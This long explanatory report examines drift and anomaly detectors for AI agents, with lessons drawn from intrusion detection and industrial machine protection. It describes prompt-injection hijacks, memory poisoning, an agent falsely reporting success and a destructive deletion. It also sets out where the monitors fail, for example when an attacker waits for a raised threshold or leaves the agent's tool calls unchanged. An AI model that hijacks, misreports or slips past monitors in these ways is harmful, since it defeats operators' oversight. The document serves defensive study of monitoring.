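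Zavrak compared them by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen attacked session scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. With metadata alone, a neural network reached 0.64. With content, the same type of network reached 0.89, and a simpler method based on decision trees reached 0.975.

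Metadata did badly because most of these attacks changed what the agent wrote or read without changing which tools it called. Metadata would be more useful against an attacker who made the refund agent look up 200 orders. Small changes were hard to detect even with content. In one test, a classifier caught 87% of attacks that altered both arguments and responses, but only 37% of those that altered arguments alone.

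Zavrak also found that assigning sessions to training and test sets at random, a common practice, inflated the classifiers' scores. The same task can then appear in both sets, and because different tasks use different tools, a classifier can learn to recognise the task instead of the attack. When no task appeared in both sets, the metadata classifier's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.64, and the content classifier's fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

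The 0.89 may still be too high. The healthy sessions came from eight language models, but every attack targeted the same one, so the content classifier might have partly recognised that model's writing style.

Zavrak trained a network on healthy sessions and then on labelled ones, but this gave no clear advantage over using the labelled sessions alone. With only 5% of the labels, training on healthy sessions first lowered the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.56. This suggests that a large archive of healthy sessions is not a substitute for labelled attacks, though it doesn't rule out a detector that learns only from healthy sessions.

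The table below compares five of these detectors. Its last column applies each false-alarm rate to the refund agent's 1,998 healthy sessions a day.

| Detector | Learned from | Harmful sessions caught | Healthy sessions flagged | False halts a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriftNet (Pinjari and Saint-Germain) | Labelled attacks | 98% | 1.5% | 30 |
| *TraceAegis* with DeepSeek-V3, clinic test | Healthy runs | 96% | 3% | 67 |
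| Decision trees on content (Zavrak) | Labelled attacks | 93% | 7% | 142 |
| SafetyDrift (Dhodapkar and Pishori) | Labelled violations | 95% | 12% | 236 |
| OpenTelemetry model (Del Rosario) | Mostly attacks | 60% | 67% | 1,332 |

The detectors were tested on different sessions, so the table does not reliably rank them. DriftNet's place at the top is especially doubtful because of how its benchmark was made.

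### Why good scores may not carry over

Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of agent detectors, including those of TraceAegis, TrajAD, DriftNet and Zavrak's classifiers. In test sets that mixed healthy and harmful sessions, the share of harmful sessions ranged from 16% to 86% across test sets, but no evaluation tested its detector at more than one share. Six evaluations did not test the detector on data from a second source. Only one included attackers who adapted to the detector.

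A classifier that only weighs words and word pairs had an AUROC of 0.999 on AgentDrift, the benchmark behind DriftNet. The text "2026" appeared in 74% of ordinary training sessions but only 5% of attacked ones, because each category of session came from its own template. A classifier can therefore do extremely well on AgentDrift without learning anything about how a hijacked agent behaves.

DriftNet's code is not public, so Abbasi and colleagues rebuilt its design and trained their version on AgentDrift. It had an AUROC of 0.998 there but only 0.48 on AgentDojo, a benchmark with recorded runs of five older commercial models. Four other detectors trained on AgentDrift scored between 0.47 and 0.52 on AgentDojo. The same five designs scored between 0.74 and 0.996 on new tasks when they were trained on AgentDojo itself. Detectors could therefore tell hijacked sessions from healthy ones, though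 again partly through shortcuts, since nearly every hijacked session contained at least one of five fixed attack phrases and no healthy session contained any.

An operator who fits a baseline to its own agent's telemetry doesn't have to move a detector between benchmarks, but the agent may later receive new tools. To test the effect of new tools, Abbasi and colleagues hid tool names from detectors that had learned to rely on them. One detector, a neural network that reads the sequence of calls, flagged 4.5% of healthy sessions when every tool name was visible and 74% when all were hidden.

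The network represented every unfamiliar tool with the same "unknown" input. This input had never occurred in training, so its effect on the score was arbitrary. Replacing a random fifth of the tool names with "unknown" during training kept the false-alarm rate between 5% and 7%. The retailer could do the same before giving its agent a new tool. But the network still became worse at separating attacked sessions from healthy ones. Its AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.79 when every tool was unfamiliar.

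Even on familiar data, a detector with a high AUROC can raise many false alarms. Another of their detectors had an AUROC of 0.88. At a threshold that caught 77% of attacks, it flagged 12% of ordinary sessions and 39% of harmless sessions that looked suspicious. If 2% of all sessions were attacks, its precision would be 11.7% if every harmless session was ordinary and 3.9% if every one looked suspicious. A product recall could therefore lower the precision of the retailer's detector by making more harmless sessions look suspicious, even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

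One method, a monitor released by Meta called AlignmentCheck, did carry over to AgentDojo. It gives a language model the user's request and the agent's actions so far, and has the model judge whether the latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. Abbasi and colleagues ran it without training it on either benchmark, and it reached an AUROC of 0.93. That score may be optimistic because Meta had already evaluated the monitor's prompt on AgentDojo.

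With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, AlignmentCheck caught 88% of hijacked AgentDojo sessions and wrongly flagged 4% of healthy ones, but on AgentDrift it flagged 31% of healthy sessions. Still, it compares an agent's actions with its instructions rather than its past behaviour, so it could detect problems that a drift score misses.

Language models are poor judges of some faults, such as an agent falsely reporting success. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* cites a study of this fault in which no combination of five judges and five prompting strategies exceeded an AUROC of 0.65.

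### Misleading measures

*MI9* reports a detection rate of 99.81%. Language models wrote the test traces and judged the results, so the figure measures how well the framework handles faults that a language model can invent and recognise, and real faults may be less obvious.

The paper's "false positive rate" also differs from the usual false-alarm rate, because it divides false alarms by all detections instead of by all healthy sessions. In the notation of the four-outcome table, it is $C/(A+C)$, or one minus precision, instead of $C/(C+D)$. If a detector made 990 correct detections and 10 false ones, the paper's measure would be 1%, but the usual false-alarm rate would be 50% if the test included only 20 healthy sessions.

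A test can also understate false alarms if its healthy sessions don't represent normal use. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) retested a detector for attacks that plant harmful material in an agent's stored memory. The original test had measured false alarms only on sessions in which an attack was present but had failed. In the new test, the detector flagged 41.2% of 4,160 ordinary sessions across 13 models. It flagged a session whenever the agent consulted its memory before sending a message, which is normal for an agent with a memory. Some models did this much more than others, so switching models could greatly change the number of false alarms.

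In *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026), "drift" has a different meaning, because the system scores the user's prompts to a coding agent rather than the agent's actions. It compares each prompt with 25 hand-written examples of good practice and 35 of known mistakes. The score is the average similarity to the three closest good examples minus the average similarity to the three closest bad ones. The agent's behaviour could therefore change greatly without affecting the score, as long as the user kept writing similar prompts.

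On 100 invented prompts, Wang raised the system's AUROC from 0.51 to 0.92. Most of the gain came from replacing general maxims, such as "simplicity over cleverness", with concrete first-person descriptions of work. The final improvement, from 0.84 to 0.92, came after Wang added examples modelled on test prompts that the system had misjudged, so it is weak evidence of how the system would perform on new prompts. Wang reports an AUROC of 0.83 for prompts from real sessions in the paper's abstract, but writes later in the paper that those results are still to come.

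Rath's *Agent Drift* (unrelated to the AgentDrift benchmark) studies how groups of agents deteriorate over long interactions. Its figures come from simulation, so they don't show how often deployed agents drift or how many of those cases a detector would catch.

### Evidence from live use

None of these studies reports how many healthy sessions a drift detector halted in a live deployment, and no vendor or operator appears to have published a count. The company trial of *TraceAegis* counted only planted anomalies. Wang used Nautilus Compass in real coding sessions and found that it raised false alerts because it treated automatic system messages as user prompts. Filtering out those messages removed an estimated 80% of false alerts, but Wang doesn't give the number before or after.

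An operator could collect much of the missing evidence by running a detector in report-only mode and having people review a random sample of sessions. Even then, missed detections would be hard to count. Suppose the retailer's detector flagged 238 of the day's 2,000 sessions, and reviewers checked 1,000 of the unflagged sessions and found no harm. The retailer could then be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of unflagged sessions were harmful. The detector could still be missing up to about five harmful sessions a day, which is more than the total of two a day in the earlier example.

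In the OpenAI case that Axios reported, the alert came weeks before the Hugging Face breach, so halting the agents that day might have prevented it. We can't compare the detection delay with the theory, because the date of the alert doesn't show when the agents began behaving unusually.

The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, while the CUSUM detector in the refund example takes about 27 minutes to detect a moderate drift. A detector could react faster to a more extreme change, but preventing the first destructive command would require a check before the command runs.

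## What has intrusion detection shown about alarms based on normal behaviour?

Drift detectors for AI agents have almost no published record of live use, but security teams have used unusual behaviour to look for intruders for about four decades. The method has worked best on programs that perform narrow, repetitive tasks. On busy networks, security tools of all kinds raise so many alarms that most teams avoid automatic responses that could interrupt business.

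### From profiles of users to profiles of programs

*An Intrusion-Detection Model* (Denning, 1987) set out a design that many later systems followed. Denning assumed that anyone who breaks into a computer, or abuses it from inside, will use it abnormally. Someone guessing a password causes many failed logins, and someone with a stolen password may log in at odd hours. The system keeps a profile of each user, with statistics such as the number of logins and the processor time each program uses. It compares new measurements with the profile and reports the unusual ones.

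One of Denning's tests flags a measurement that lies more than $d$ standard deviations from its past mean. Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that a healthy measurement does this with probability at most $1/d^2$, whatever its distribution. At four standard deviations, the limit is 6.25%, or 125 of the refund agent's 2,000 daily sessions. If the measurements were normally distributed, the test would flag about one healthy session every eight days. The retailer can't tell which figure is closer without checking real sessions.

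People are hard to profile because they install new software, take on new work and change their habits. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, profiled programs instead. They monitored only programs that run with full administrative rights. These programs can do the most damage, but each has a limited job and behaves much the same from day to day. A program acts through system calls, which are requests to the operating system, such as to open a file or reserve memory.

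Their method records which calls follow which. Suppose a healthy program makes these eight calls: open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close. (The call "mmap" maps a file into memory, and "getrlimit" asks how much of a resource the program may use.) Looking up to three places ahead gives this baseline:

| Call | One place later | Two places later | Three places later |
|---|---|---|---|
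| open | read, getrlimit | mmap | mmap, close |
| read | mmap | mmap | open |
| mmap | mmap, open, close | open, getrlimit | getrlimit, mmap |
| getrlimit | mmap | close | |

Suppose the program runs again, but its fourth call is "open" instead of "mmap". That puts an "open" three places after the first "open" and two places after "read". The changed call is followed by "open" one place later and "getrlimit" two places later. The baseline contains none of these four pairings at these distances, so one changed call produces four mismatches out of 18 comparisons, or 22%.

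Forrest and colleagues tested the method mainly on sendmail, a program that delivers email. They wrote 112 messages to exercise as many of its normal functions as they could, which produced over 1.5 million system calls. New patterns almost stopped appearing after about 3,000 calls. With a window of six calls, the baseline had about 1,500 entries. Unix had about 180 system calls, so 162,000 entries were possible. Sendmail used fewer than 1% of them, so abnormal behaviour could produce many entries that were not in the baseline.

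| Activity | Mismatches, with a window of six calls |
|---|---|
| Attack that used sendmail to alter a file | 4.1% |
| Attack that ran its own code inside sendmail, four runs | 1.5% to 4.2% |
| Attack on the printing program, against that program's own baseline | 1.4% |
| Attack through an old email alias | 0.3% |
| Two attacks that failed | 0.4% and 1.7% |
| Accidental loop of forwarded email | 1.8% |

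All four kinds of attack differed detectably from the baseline, although it contained no examples of attacks. But the accidental loop scored higher than two of the successful attacks, so no threshold could have caught every attack and ignored the loop. The experiment also gave no false-alarm rate, because the healthy messages were the same ones used to build the baseline. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998) later traced programs in a live environment to study false alarms.

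Forrest and colleagues expected their method to miss some attacks, because an intruder who logs in with a stolen password can use every program normally. The method also ignores the details of each system call, such as which file the program opens.

### The DARPA tests

DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored the first large comparisons of intrusion detectors in 1998 and 1999. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory built a test network that imitated an Air Force base, used software to simulate hundreds of people at work, and attacked a few target machines. Simulating the traffic avoided the privacy problems of recording real users.

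Six research groups took part in the 1998 evaluation. For attacks that disable a service and attacks that let an outsider into a machine, the best systems caught about 80% of those that had appeared in the training data. They caught fewer than 25% of new ones, even when allowed many false alarms. The laboratory therefore added more new attacks the following year, along with two weeks of attack-free traffic from which detectors could learn normal behaviour.

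The results hardly improved. *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (Lippmann, Haines and colleagues) compared the best system in each category of attack at no more than ten false alarms a day. On average, these systems caught 72% of old attacks and 19% of new ones. No system detected any instance of ten of the 58 attack types.

Many of the systems relied on rules and missed new attacks because nobody had written a rule for them. This is a good argument for anomaly detection, but only weak evidence that it works. One anomaly detector, which used a neural network to learn sequences of system calls, caught all 11 attacks in which an ordinary user of a Solaris machine gained administrator rights, as did two rule-based systems. With so few attacks, a detector that caught only three-quarters in the long run would still have a 4% chance of catching all 11.

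Lippmann and colleagues also found that almost every system reached its best detection rate with no more than ten false alarms a day. Some of the anomaly detectors were exceptions and could catch more attacks only by raising more false alarms.

McHugh, in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, questioned whether those false-alarm counts meant anything. Lincoln Laboratory said its simulated traffic resembled real traffic, but published no evidence that the two would cause similar numbers of false alarms. Real networks carry a lot of harmless junk traffic, such as malformed packets and sudden floods of messages from badly written software. McHugh found no sign that the simulation included it.

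The simulated base also had very little traffic. It averaged about 38 kilobits per second in 1999, whereas McHugh cites 500 for one university building with about 100 workstations and 10,000 for a whole engineering school. McHugh expected false alarms to rise in proportion to traffic if the mix of traffic stayed the same. Ten a day on the simulated base would then become about 130 a day in the building and 2,600 across the school. Lippmann and colleagues thought that more than a few hundred a day would make a detector too expensive to run.

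McHugh had other criticisms, mostly of the 1998 test. The training data contained attacks, which makes it a poor record of normal behaviour even though the laboratory had labelled them. Most attacks hit a handful of machines, so a participant could have reduced false alarms by ignoring the other machines, though McHugh did not accuse anyone of doing so.

These criticisms cast more doubt on the false-alarm counts than on the gap between old and new attacks, because both kinds of attack were hidden in the same simulated traffic. Similarly, an operator who tests a drift detector on invented customer requests can't learn how often real customers will set it off.

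### Why research systems were rarely deployed

By 2010, researchers had been publishing anomaly detectors for more than two decades, yet organisations mostly used tools that looked for known attacks. In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why machine learning had done so much better at tasks such as filtering spam and recommending products than at detecting intrusions.

"Outside the Closed World" argues that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its examples than at finding things unlike them. A spam filter learns from both spam and ordinary email, but an anomaly detector usually has examples only of ordinary activity and has to treat everything else as suspicious. That would be reasonable if the examples covered all legitimate activity, the "closed world" of the title, but on a real network they never do.

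Mistakes are also unusually harmful in intrusion detection. A shop loses very little by recommending the wrong book, but an analyst may spend hours on a false alarm, and a missed intrusion can be a disaster. The base-rate problem that Axelsson described makes this worse, because nearly all the activity is healthy.

Even when nothing is wrong, the amount of network traffic and the mix of applications can change completely within seconds or hours. Averaging over a longer period gives a steadier baseline but hides small attacks, and it would also hide the refund agent's 200 stolen order records. Good test data was scarce too, because organisations rarely share recordings of their own networks, and researchers kept using the DARPA data because they had nothing better.

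Sommer and Paxson emphasised what they called the semantic gap. A detector can report that activity is unusual, but the operator needs to know whether it is an attack. The answer often depends on local rules about what people may do, which a model of past traffic doesn't contain. They recommended aiming anomaly detection at a narrow, well-understood threat and finding out why a detector works before trusting its score.

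Some of these problems are smaller for an AI agent. The retailer owns its agent's telemetry and can record the customer's request alongside each tool call, whereas someone monitoring a network may see only encrypted packets. A refund is usually easy to explain if the record shows that the customer asked for one. But the retailer still has few examples of successful attacks, and the request can mislead it if the customer is trying to deceive the agent.

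### What analysts mean by a false alarm

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, studied the people who check alarms in security operations centres, the teams that monitor organisations' networks. They surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven centres, five of them in the UK. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools often raised alarms when nothing had happened, and two disagreed. The 99% in the title is one analyst's estimate.

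In the interviews, analysts used "false positive" for two different things. Sometimes the tool was wrong. One centre's customer sold a product called a "drop table", and every sale set off an alarm for a database attack, because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. At other times the tool correctly detected what it was designed to detect, but there was a legitimate reason for what it found. Analysts called these alarms "benign triggers". A typical case was an alarm about an outdated version of Java on a machine whose owner had knowingly kept that version.

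One experienced analyst thought benign triggers were the more common kind, and Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that they made up most of the 99%. The confusion may also help explain why analysts in an earlier study by Kokulu and colleagues didn't consider false positives a serious problem. Halting an agent for either reason would be a false halt. Rewriting a bad rule would fix the drop-table alarm, but handling benign triggers requires information from outside the detector.

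Two of the analysts' stories involve the kind of change a learned baseline would flag. In one, analysts investigated a huge rise in a type of network message and learned that someone had installed a new security tool without telling them or the networking team, who sat next to them. In the other, analysts were puzzled when a customer's network went silent on a Friday, which happened because the customer had a different working week. A retailer could cause the same confusion by changing its refund agent's model without warning the people who watch its drift score.

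In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues examined 115 million alerts that a supercomputing centre's security team received between 2018 and 2022. The team received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. Checking each for one minute would take at least 400 hours of work a day.

Benign activity triggered 49% of the alerts, and failed attacks triggered 27%. Only 0.01%, or about 11,500 alerts, were connected to the 11 successful attacks in those years, which is roughly 1,000 per attack. An attack can therefore set off many alerts and still be hard to find among the others. The team detected most successful attacks within a day, but then took an average of 53 days to investigate them.

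These figures cover security alerts in general, so they don't measure the precision of learned baselines. Only two of the 20 practitioners in Alahmadi and colleagues' survey used tools based on machine learning. One interviewed analyst expected such tools to raise many false alarms because "humans aren't exactly going to be normal".

By 2026, most respondents to the Abnormal AI survey said they kept baselines for people's sign-ins. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), who studied how analysts sort through alarms, still called the number of false alarms overwhelming.

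### Responding without waiting for a person

In 2013, thieves planted software on the network of Target, a US retailer, to steal customers' card details. Target's $1.6 million detection tool raised an alarm about the software. Analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm to a team in Minneapolis, which did nothing. The tool could have deleted the malicious file automatically, but Target's security staff had turned that feature off. Alahmadi and colleagues say turning off such features is not unusual, because most security teams don't trust their tools enough to let them interrupt business.

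Incentives also affect which alarms analysts pass on. Many centres monitor other companies' networks under contract, and one analyst said the centre could notify customers but had no authority to shut down their communications. Other practitioners described fines for making a service unavailable and a fear of failing to report something. The safest choice for an analyst is then to pass on every doubtful alarm and let the customer decide what to do.

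Some security tools act without human approval. An intrusion prevention system, for example, sits in the path of network traffic and can drop packets before they reach their destination. Operators usually let it do this when traffic matches a known attack, which is much stronger evidence than a high anomaly score.

Microsoft's Defender products can also disable a person's account automatically, using a feature called automatic attack disruption. It combines signals from email, devices, applications and sign-ins into a single incident and acts when together they indicate an attack in progress, so one strange login isn't enough. This is a much higher standard than crossing a drift threshold.

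The supercomputing centre shows why such a standard is necessary. It had about 17,000 users and received more alerts than that even on a quiet day. Many alerts concerned outside machines rather than users' accounts, but an automatic response to even a small share of the alerts would have locked out many researchers. To judge how disruptive such a product is, an operator needs to know both its precision and how many healthy accounts it disables each day.

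A gentler response can make false alarms more tolerable. *Automated Response Using System-Call Delay* (Somayaji and Forrest, 2000) described a system called pH that monitored every program on a computer and slowed down any that made unusual sequences of system calls. The delay doubled with each recent anomaly, so an isolated anomaly barely slowed a program, while a long run could nearly halt it. Somayaji and Forrest considered it infeasible to eliminate false alarms, so they wanted a response that would let a healthy program keep running.

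In one test, an attack took over the program that handles remote logins and used it to open a shell, a program for typing commands. The shell inherited pH's delay of 0.64 seconds per system call. Even if the shell had then behaved normally, the delay would have lasted for 125 calls, or at least 80 seconds. That might make an impatient attacker think the attack had failed, but it wouldn't stop a patient one. pH did stop the attack when it also blocked programs with enough anomalies from starting new programs, although the attack code then kept retrying in an endless loop.

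Somayaji (2002) explained that slowing a suspicious program also gives users time to decide whether to take further action. The retailer could delay its agent's refunds in the same way. If the delay started at one second and doubled with every further unusual refund, the first customer would hardly notice, but the eleventh refund would wait 17 minutes. Refunds can usually wait, but delaying an agent that blocks fraudulent payments would do more harm, because the fraud would continue in the meantime.

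### How well the comparison fits AI agents

Forrest and colleagues' method depended on a healthy program consistently making similar sequences of calls, and on an attack producing sequences the program didn't normally make. AI agents meet these two conditions to different degrees.

Sendmail met the first condition because its code was fixed. A language model generates each of an agent's calls afresh, so the agent may handle the same request in different ways. But an agent with few tools and a set procedure, like the one in the company trial of *TraceAegis*, can't vary much. Such an agent should be easier to profile than a person, whose behaviour can change because of a holiday, a new project or a bad day.

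A general coding agent is harder to profile because it can run almost any command, and a new project may call for commands it has never used. Conventional software can have the same problem. Somayaji and Forrest found that bash, the standard shell on most Linux systems, tended not to reach a stable profile. Netscape, a web browser of the time, ran several activities inside one process, which mixed their system calls in apparently random patterns. Somayaji and Forrest noted that pH could avoid this when the operating system let it monitor each activity separately. An operator whose agent runs several subagents at once could likewise record each one's calls separately.

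A coding agent may have no routine, but it has habits, which Badertdinov and Golubev used to tell configurations apart. An operator could build a baseline from such habits, for example how often the agent runs tests after editing a file. This baseline would detect a change of model very well but might miss an attacker, who has no reason to change how often the agent runs tests.

The retailer can check the first condition by repeating the sendmail experiment. It would record sessions in order and count the new patterns that each further 1,000 calls add to the baseline. If the count falls close to zero, the agent has a stable routine. If new patterns keep appearing after weeks of healthy work, new tasks will probably cause many false alarms.

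But a baseline that stops growing isn't always useful. With three tools and a look-ahead of three calls, only 27 entries are possible. Two weeks of healthy sessions could easily contain all of them, after which no sequence would count as abnormal. One look-up often follows another in normal work, so the theft of 200 customers' order details would produce no mismatches. To detect it, the retailer would also have to count the calls.

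The second condition is a bigger problem. One of the attacks on sendmail replaced part of the running program with the attacker's own code, which made different system calls. An attacker who plants an instruction in a customer's message changes what the agent is trying to do, but leaves it with the same tools. This is closer to an intruder using a stolen password, which Forrest and colleagues expected to miss. Zavrak's metadata classifiers did badly for the same reason.

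Agents also differ from people in ways that affect how an operator should respond to an alarm. The retailer can build a baseline for its busy refund agent in days, but might need months for an employee who signs in twice a day. However, a new model can change the behaviour of every copy of an agent at once, while an employee's habits rarely change completely overnight.

When a person's account behaves strangely, an analyst can phone the owner to ask why. An agent's explanation is less reliable, because an attacker who controls the agent may also control what it writes. The analyst has to ask someone else, such as the engineer who last changed the agent or the customer who supposedly requested a refund.

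## What has industrial machine monitoring shown about automatic shutdown?

Plant engineers trust monitors to stop some of their most valuable machines, whereas most security teams still avoid automatic responses. But engineers seldom let a monitor stop a machine just because it departs from its normal behaviour. Usually a change in vibration prompts an inspection, and the machine trips, or shuts down automatically, only when a reading crosses a fixed limit.

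### Alert levels and trip levels

A worn bearing or an unbalanced shaft makes a machine shake. Sensors on the casing, or probes that measure the gap to the spinning shaft, pick up the movement. Software then reduces the signal to a few features, such as the overall speed of the vibration in millimetres per second and its strength at the frequency a damaged gear would produce. Readings taken while the machine is healthy serve as the baseline.

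ISO 20816-1 (ISO, 2016), the general international standard on machine vibration, gives separate guidance on alarms and trips. It assesses vibration by how strong it is and how much it has changed.

Fabrico, a maintenance-software company, explains how to set alarm and trip levels under a companion standard, ISO 20816-3. The alarm level is the machine's own baseline plus 25% of a fixed limit, which is the highest reading acceptable for long-term running. For one common class of machine that limit is 2.8 mm/s, so the alarm is 0.7 mm/s above the baseline. A motor that usually reads 1.2 mm/s should have its alarm at 1.9 mm/s, and one that usually reads 2.5 mm/s should have it at 3.2 mm/s. Both should trip at no more than about 5.6 mm/s, because the trip level depends on what motors of that class can withstand, not on each motor's baseline.

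ISO also caps the alarm level, normally at 3.5 mm/s for this class, however high the baseline is. This limits the damage from a baseline that creeps upwards. A rolling baseline missed the refund agent's slow 12-week drift, but a fixed alarm for any week in which refunds exceeded 28% of calls would have caught it in the ninth week.

Vibromera, which publishes guides to these standards, describes the lower level as an early warning that calls for investigation and the higher one as an absolute limit. The levels call for different responses partly because vibration can rise from a heavier load as well as from damage, and partly because many faults develop slowly. Power Transmission Engineering's *The extreme ends of turbine condition monitoring*, written by the monitoring company ONYX, describes a wind-turbine bearing that had just begun to flake. ONYX told the site to "inspect when convenient",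 within three to six months. The turbine kept running, and the site replaced the bearing 1,100 days after the first detection, so an automatic shutdown at the first sign of damage would have stopped the turbine about three years earlier than necessary.

The American Petroleum Institute's standard API 670 covers systems that protect turbines, compressors and other large machines from faults that leave no time for an inspection. According to Meggitt's *General API 670 requirements for machinery protection systems*, the monitor raises one alarm at an alert level and another at a danger level, and the danger alarm commonly operates a relay that starts a safe shutdown. Emerson's *Rotating Machinery Protection and API Standard 670* gives a typical reaction time of 100 milliseconds. It also describes API 670 as a purchasing specification, so each plant decides whether to adopt it.

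Fixed limits also work on machines that have no history from which to learn a baseline. Digital Refining's *The filter setting challenge* describes a new hydrogen compressor that tripped during its first start-up because vibration had reached the default limits. A seized pin in the mechanism that drives the piston had caused the vibration.

A limit that suits steady running may be wrong at other times. A machine can shake violently for a moment as it accelerates through a speed at which it resonates. Vibrationdata explains that monitors therefore raise the trip level during start-up, typically by a factor of two or three, and restore it at operating speed. The retailer could likewise temporarily raise its drift threshold after a model update or during a product recall, but an attacker could wait for the higher threshold before acting.

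### The cost of a false trip

A false trip often stops the whole process that depends on the machine. Meggitt says restarting can take many hours and sometimes more than a day. It treats this as an economic problem rather than a safety one, because safety engineers count a stopped machine as safe. Functional safety, the discipline that sets reliability targets for such systems, therefore deals with missed trips. Digital Refining notes that the two main functional safety standards, IEC 61508 and IEC 61511, do not address false trips, so a plant could comply with both and still shut down unnecessarily every month.

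The plant's owner has to put a price on false trips separately. If a false trip costs $100,000 in lost production and a missed trip destroys a $5 million compressor, then by the rule for halting agents, a trip is worthwhile when the chance of real danger is more than about 2%. A plant with expensive machines can therefore reasonably tolerate many false trips for each real one. However, the calculation assumes that stopping does no harm beyond the lost production. This is false for a helicopter in flight and may be false for an agent halfway through a task.

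### Two votes out of three

Critical machines often have three sensors for the same measurement and shut down automatically only if at least two readings exceed the limit. Operations Engineer's *Preventing overspeeds* explains that API 670 requires this arrangement for electronic systems that stop a machine from spinning too fast. The three circuits must be independent, and the system can't share components with the machine's ordinary controls.

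Suppose each sensor has a probability $p$ of wrongly calling for a trip during some period. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two do so is

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 3p^2 - 2p^3.$$

The same formula gives the chance of a missed trip if $p$ is the probability that a sensor fails to respond to real danger. When both probabilities are 1%, the options compare as follows.

| Sensors needed for a trip | False trips | Missed trips |
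|---|---|---|
| The only sensor | 1% | 1% |
| Any one of three | 2.97% | 0.0001% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 2.97% |

If only missed trips matter, the safest arrangement is to let any one of three sensors trip the machine. Requiring two of the three to agree is the only arrangement in the table that gives both fewer missed trips and fewer false trips than a single sensor, an improvement that moving a threshold can't achieve.

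The benefit shrinks quickly when sensors fail together, for example because a technician has entered the same wrong setting in all three. Suppose each sensor still has a 1% chance of a false reading, but a tenth of that chance comes from a fault that affects all three. The shared fault causes false trips 0.1% of the time, and coincidences between separate faults add about 0.024%. The total, 0.124%, is about an eighth of the rate for one sensor, but four times the rate calculated for independent faults. If a tenth of missed readings also have a shared cause, the chance that all three sensors miss the danger rises a thousandfold, from 0.0001% to 0.1%.

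The retailer could apply the same vote to three drift detectors. If each had SafetyDrift's error rates and their mistakes were independent, false halts would fall from 236 a day to 77, and the share of harmful sessions missed would fall from 5.3% to 0.8%. If half of each detector's false alarms came from causes that triggered all three, such as a product recall, about 139 false halts a day would remain. The detectors should therefore use different records, as should a second check before revocation. Using different records is also closer to what API 670 requires.

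### G-REDL: a warning that people explained away

Helicopter operators can't shut down a gearbox in flight, so their equivalent of a halt is to ground the helicopter before its next flight. On 1 April 2009, the main gearbox of a Super Puma registered G-REDL broke up over the North Sea. The main rotor came off and all 16 people on board died. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *Aircraft Accident Report 2/2011* (2011) traced the failure to a fatigue crack in one of the eight planet gears in the gearbox's second stage.

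The helicopter had a vibration monitor with 18 accelerometers. Its software calculated condition indicators, some of which had amber and red thresholds based on data from the fleet and from individual helicopters. The part of the gearbox that failed had 98 indicators, but only 18 had thresholds, and none of those were for bearings. The crack had probably started in a bearing surface inside the gear. Magnetic detectors also collected metal chips from the gearbox oil. The operator regarded none of this as an automatic control, and engineers saw most of the results only after downloading them on the ground.

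On 24 March, the chip detector for that part of the gearbox registered 667 warnings, and nobody saw them. The memory card had probably filled up during more than ten hours of running. The system hadn't closed the card properly, so the ground software displayed no alerts, and the recording fault looked the same as a healthy gearbox. Many industrial monitors avoid this by checking their own sensors and reporting sensor failures separately, as Vibrationdata describes. An operator of AI agents could raise an alarm when telemetry is incomplete, instead of scoring the agent on whatever data has arrived.

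The card worked the next day. It recorded 76 warnings on the first set of flights and 94 on the second, and an engineer found a metal particle almost 3 mm long on the detector. The operator planned to replace the gearbox. The maintenance manual also called for engineers to open the affected module and check the magnets inside for more particles, but they didn't consult that procedure.

Engineers had meanwhile noticed an unusual vibration trend in a different gear, which later turned out to be an error in the ground software. They phoned the manufacturer about the trend and mentioned the particle in the same call. According to the manufacturer, its specialist believed after the call that the particles had come from another part of the gearbox. The specialist recommended some checks and wrote in an email that if these found nothing abnormal there was "no need to ground the aircraft". The engineers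 concluded that the particle was a flake of silver or cadmium plating, which the manual described as unimportant, and cancelled the replacement.

They had some reason to expect a harmless explanation. The operator had replaced the rotor head on 1 March, and the Air Accidents Investigation Branch found that this job often left particles in the gearbox. A rule to ground every helicopter with a particle would probably have saved G-REDL, but it would also have grounded healthy helicopters after routine maintenance. Opening the module would have cost less than grounding them all, and it would have provided evidence that the detector couldn't.

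Extra inspections after every return to Aberdeen found no more particles, and the helicopter flew for about 36 hours between the discovery and the accident. No vibration indicator relevant to the failure crossed a threshold on the last day. The manufacturer later recalculated the raw data and found two rising trends, but its experts said the trends wouldn't have led them to recommend any maintenance.

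About three minutes before the gearbox failed, the same chip detector registered another warning, but it had no display in the cockpit. The co-pilot radioed that the helicopter was serviceable, and two and a half seconds later the crew received their first warning, a loss of oil pressure. By then the gearbox was breaking up, and an automatic system would have had no safe action left.

### LN-OJF: no warning to act on

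After the G-REDL accident, the manufacturer removed a ring of magnets that had trapped particles before they reached the detector. It also introduced stricter inspections and clearer instructions for identifying particles. European regulators considered these measures adequate. On 29 April 2016, the same type of gear broke in a related helicopter, LN-OJF, which lost its main rotor near Turøy in Norway, killing all 13 people on board.

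The Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Report on the Air Accident near Turøy* (2018) found no rising trend or abnormal vibration in the monitoring data, and concluded that the vibration system could not detect the kind of fracture that occurred. Nobody had found any metal particles during the gearbox's 260 flying hours on the helicopter, although the chip detectors had no apparent fault and staff had followed the inspection procedures.

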